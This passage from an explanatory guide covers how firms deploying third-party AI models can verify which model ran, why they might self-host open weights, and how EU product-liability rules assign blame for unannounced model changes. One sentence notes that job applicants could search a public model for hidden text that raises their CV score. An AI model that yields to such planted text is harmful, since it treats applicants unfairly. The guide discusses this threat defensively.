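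At that speed, proving the answers to all 2,000 weekly applications would take up to 500 hours, and a week has 168. The firm could instead choose 20 applications at random after it has received the answers, and proving those would take at most five hours. If the model provider had used a different model for 16% of requests, the chance that all 20 checks would miss it is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. If it had done so for only 1%, the chance would be 82%. Large closed models are also likely to have far more than 13 billion parameters, and proofs need more computation as models get larger.

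Secure hardware is much faster. A processor with a protected mode can sign a statement of which software and weights it loaded, and the customer checks the signature. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that this mode slowed typical language model requests by less than 7% on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The customer has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering, and the model provider has to agree to publish a reference code for each release.

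All these methods show which model ran, not how well it works. If the committed model undervalues foreign school certificates, the proof will still be valid. The methods also miss hidden instructions and filters unless the proof covers them. The firm should ask for this kind of evidence when it negotiates, but it can't yet count on getting it when planning a product.

### Run an open-weight model

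An integrator can avoid most of these difficulties by downloading and running a model whose weights are public, but may lose accuracy. Suppose an open-weight model passes 65% of the tasks in a coding test, and a leading closed model passes 85% at ten times the cost. The open-weight model would then fail more than twice as many tasks.

Scoring CVs for shop jobs is easier than many programming tasks, so the gap may be much smaller there. The firm can check this in an afternoon by running its 1,000 reference applications through both models and applying the same 2-point tolerance it uses for successors.

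If the tenfold price difference held for the ranking tool, the API bill would fall from $840 to $84 a year, a trivial saving beside the cost of the assessors. Hosting the model could cost far more than either bill. A server rented for $20 an hour would cost about $175,000 a year if it ran continuously, or $7,300 if the firm switched it on for an hour each night to score the day's applications. The firm would also need someone to maintain it.

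Self-hosting helps most with duties that concern time:

- **Fixed versions.** The firm keeps the weights, the serving software and a digital fingerprint of both. No supplier can redirect the name or retire the model.
- **Retesting.** The model changes only when the firm changes it, so the firm can test first. It still has to watch live results, because applicants and job descriptions change.
- **Evidence.** If an authority questions the 2027 accuracy figure in 2032, the firm can run the test again, as long as it has hardware that can still run the software.
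- **Logs and access.** All the logs are under the firm's control, and it can give a notified body the parameters that Annex VII mentions.

Other duties are as hard to meet as before. Public weights rarely come with the training data, so the firm still can't search that data for its test cases or examine how the developer collected it. The firm may also receive less documentation, because Article 53(2) of the Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing the file for integrators, unless the model poses systemic risk.

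With the weights, the firm can run deeper tests, but these don't provide a guarantee for every possible CV either. Manipulation may become easier, since an applicant who learns which model the tool uses can download it and search for hidden text that raises the score. The firm also takes over the security updates and server faults that the model provider used to handle.

Renting the same open model from a hosting company gives up the main advantage. Most of the suspected changes Chauvin and colleagues found were in open-weight models at such hosts. The customer can at least compare the host's answers with those produced by the public weights, which is impossible with a closed model.

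For the ranking tool, the sensible compromise is to keep the closed model if it scores clearly better and have a tested open-weight model as a backup. If the closed model is withdrawn with 60 days' notice, the open-weight model will still be available, and employers would get slightly less accurate rankings instead of losing them entirely. A product that must be assessed by a notified body has a stronger reason to use open weights from the start.

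### Who pays for an unnoticed change

If a change gets past all these measures and harms somebody, the EU's new product liability rules may apply. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive.

The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. Software now counts as a product, including software used over the internet, and the recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

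These rules will rarely help a rejected job applicant. They compensate for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that isn't used professionally. They don't cover a lost job opportunity. According to the directive's recitals, discrimination and pure economic loss don't trigger liability by themselves.

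The directive matters far more when an integrator sells hospitals a tool that uses a closed model to warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations. If the model provider changes its serving software, the tool could stop recognising one combination, and a patient could be injured.

The patient can claim from the integrator, as manufacturer of the tool, and from the model provider if a defect in the model made the tool defective. The directive's definition of a component includes a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions, and a model behind an API fits that definition well. If the model provider is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative can be liable too.

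Both companies have some obvious defences:

| Argument | Rule | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator: the tool was safe when we sold it | Article 11(2) removes this defence for software, updates and connected services within the manufacturer's control | Fails |
| Integrator: we couldn't see inside the model | Article 11(1)(e) asks whether the state of scientific knowledge allowed anyone to discover the defect | Usually fails |
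| Integrator: another company caused the harm | Article 13 doesn't let a third party's act reduce liability for a defective product | Fails |
| Model provider: the tool's design caused the defect | Article 11(1)(f) protects a component maker in that case | May succeed, for example if the prompt left out the patient's other medicines |
| Either: our contract excludes liability | Article 15 disregards such clauses against the injured person | Fails |

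The integrator's best remaining argument is that the change was outside its control. Under Article 4(5), a component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplied it or "authorises or consents to" its supply by somebody else. An integrator whose contract forbade unannounced changes could argue that it never consented to this one. But it chose the model and connected the tool to it, and it can still update the tool itself, which the definition also counts as control. A court is unlikely to hold a breach of contract between two companies against the patient.

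The model provider's best argument is that its model wasn't defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and it is hard to say what that means for a general-purpose model. The more clearly the provider advertised medical uses, the weaker this argument becomes.

If the integrator and the model provider are both liable, the patient can collect the whole sum from either. Suppose the patient claims €200,000 from the integrator, which is easier to identify. The integrator can then seek a contribution from the provider under national law, but API terms often cap liability at the fees paid over the previous year. If those fees were €10,000 and the cap holds, the integrator bears €190,000. The directive expressly lets micro and small enterprises that make software agree with their customers to exclude such claims, but it doesn't settle whether a large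 company's cap is enforceable.

Under Article 8(1), an integrator is liable for an open-weight component in the same way. If the developer released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the directive doesn't apply to the developer, and the integrator bears the liability alone. Whether a company that gives away weights to promote its cloud service acts commercially is debatable.

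Records can decide the case because a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The recitals give a product that lacks legally required logging as an example of breaking those rules. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is therefore far too short for a medical tool.

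An applicant who suffers discrimination from the ranking tool would normally sue the employer under national equality law. The employer would then claim against the firm under their contract, and the firm would claim against the model provider. If ten applicants each won €5,000, the firm might owe the employer €50,000 but recover no more than $840 from the provider, if the provider's liability is capped at a year's API fees.

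The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims against AI companies. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

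The firm therefore has to settle the question by contract. It should ask the model provider for a separate, higher liability cap for harm from unannounced changes, and promise employers only what it can test. It should also ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers faults in a model that another company runs.
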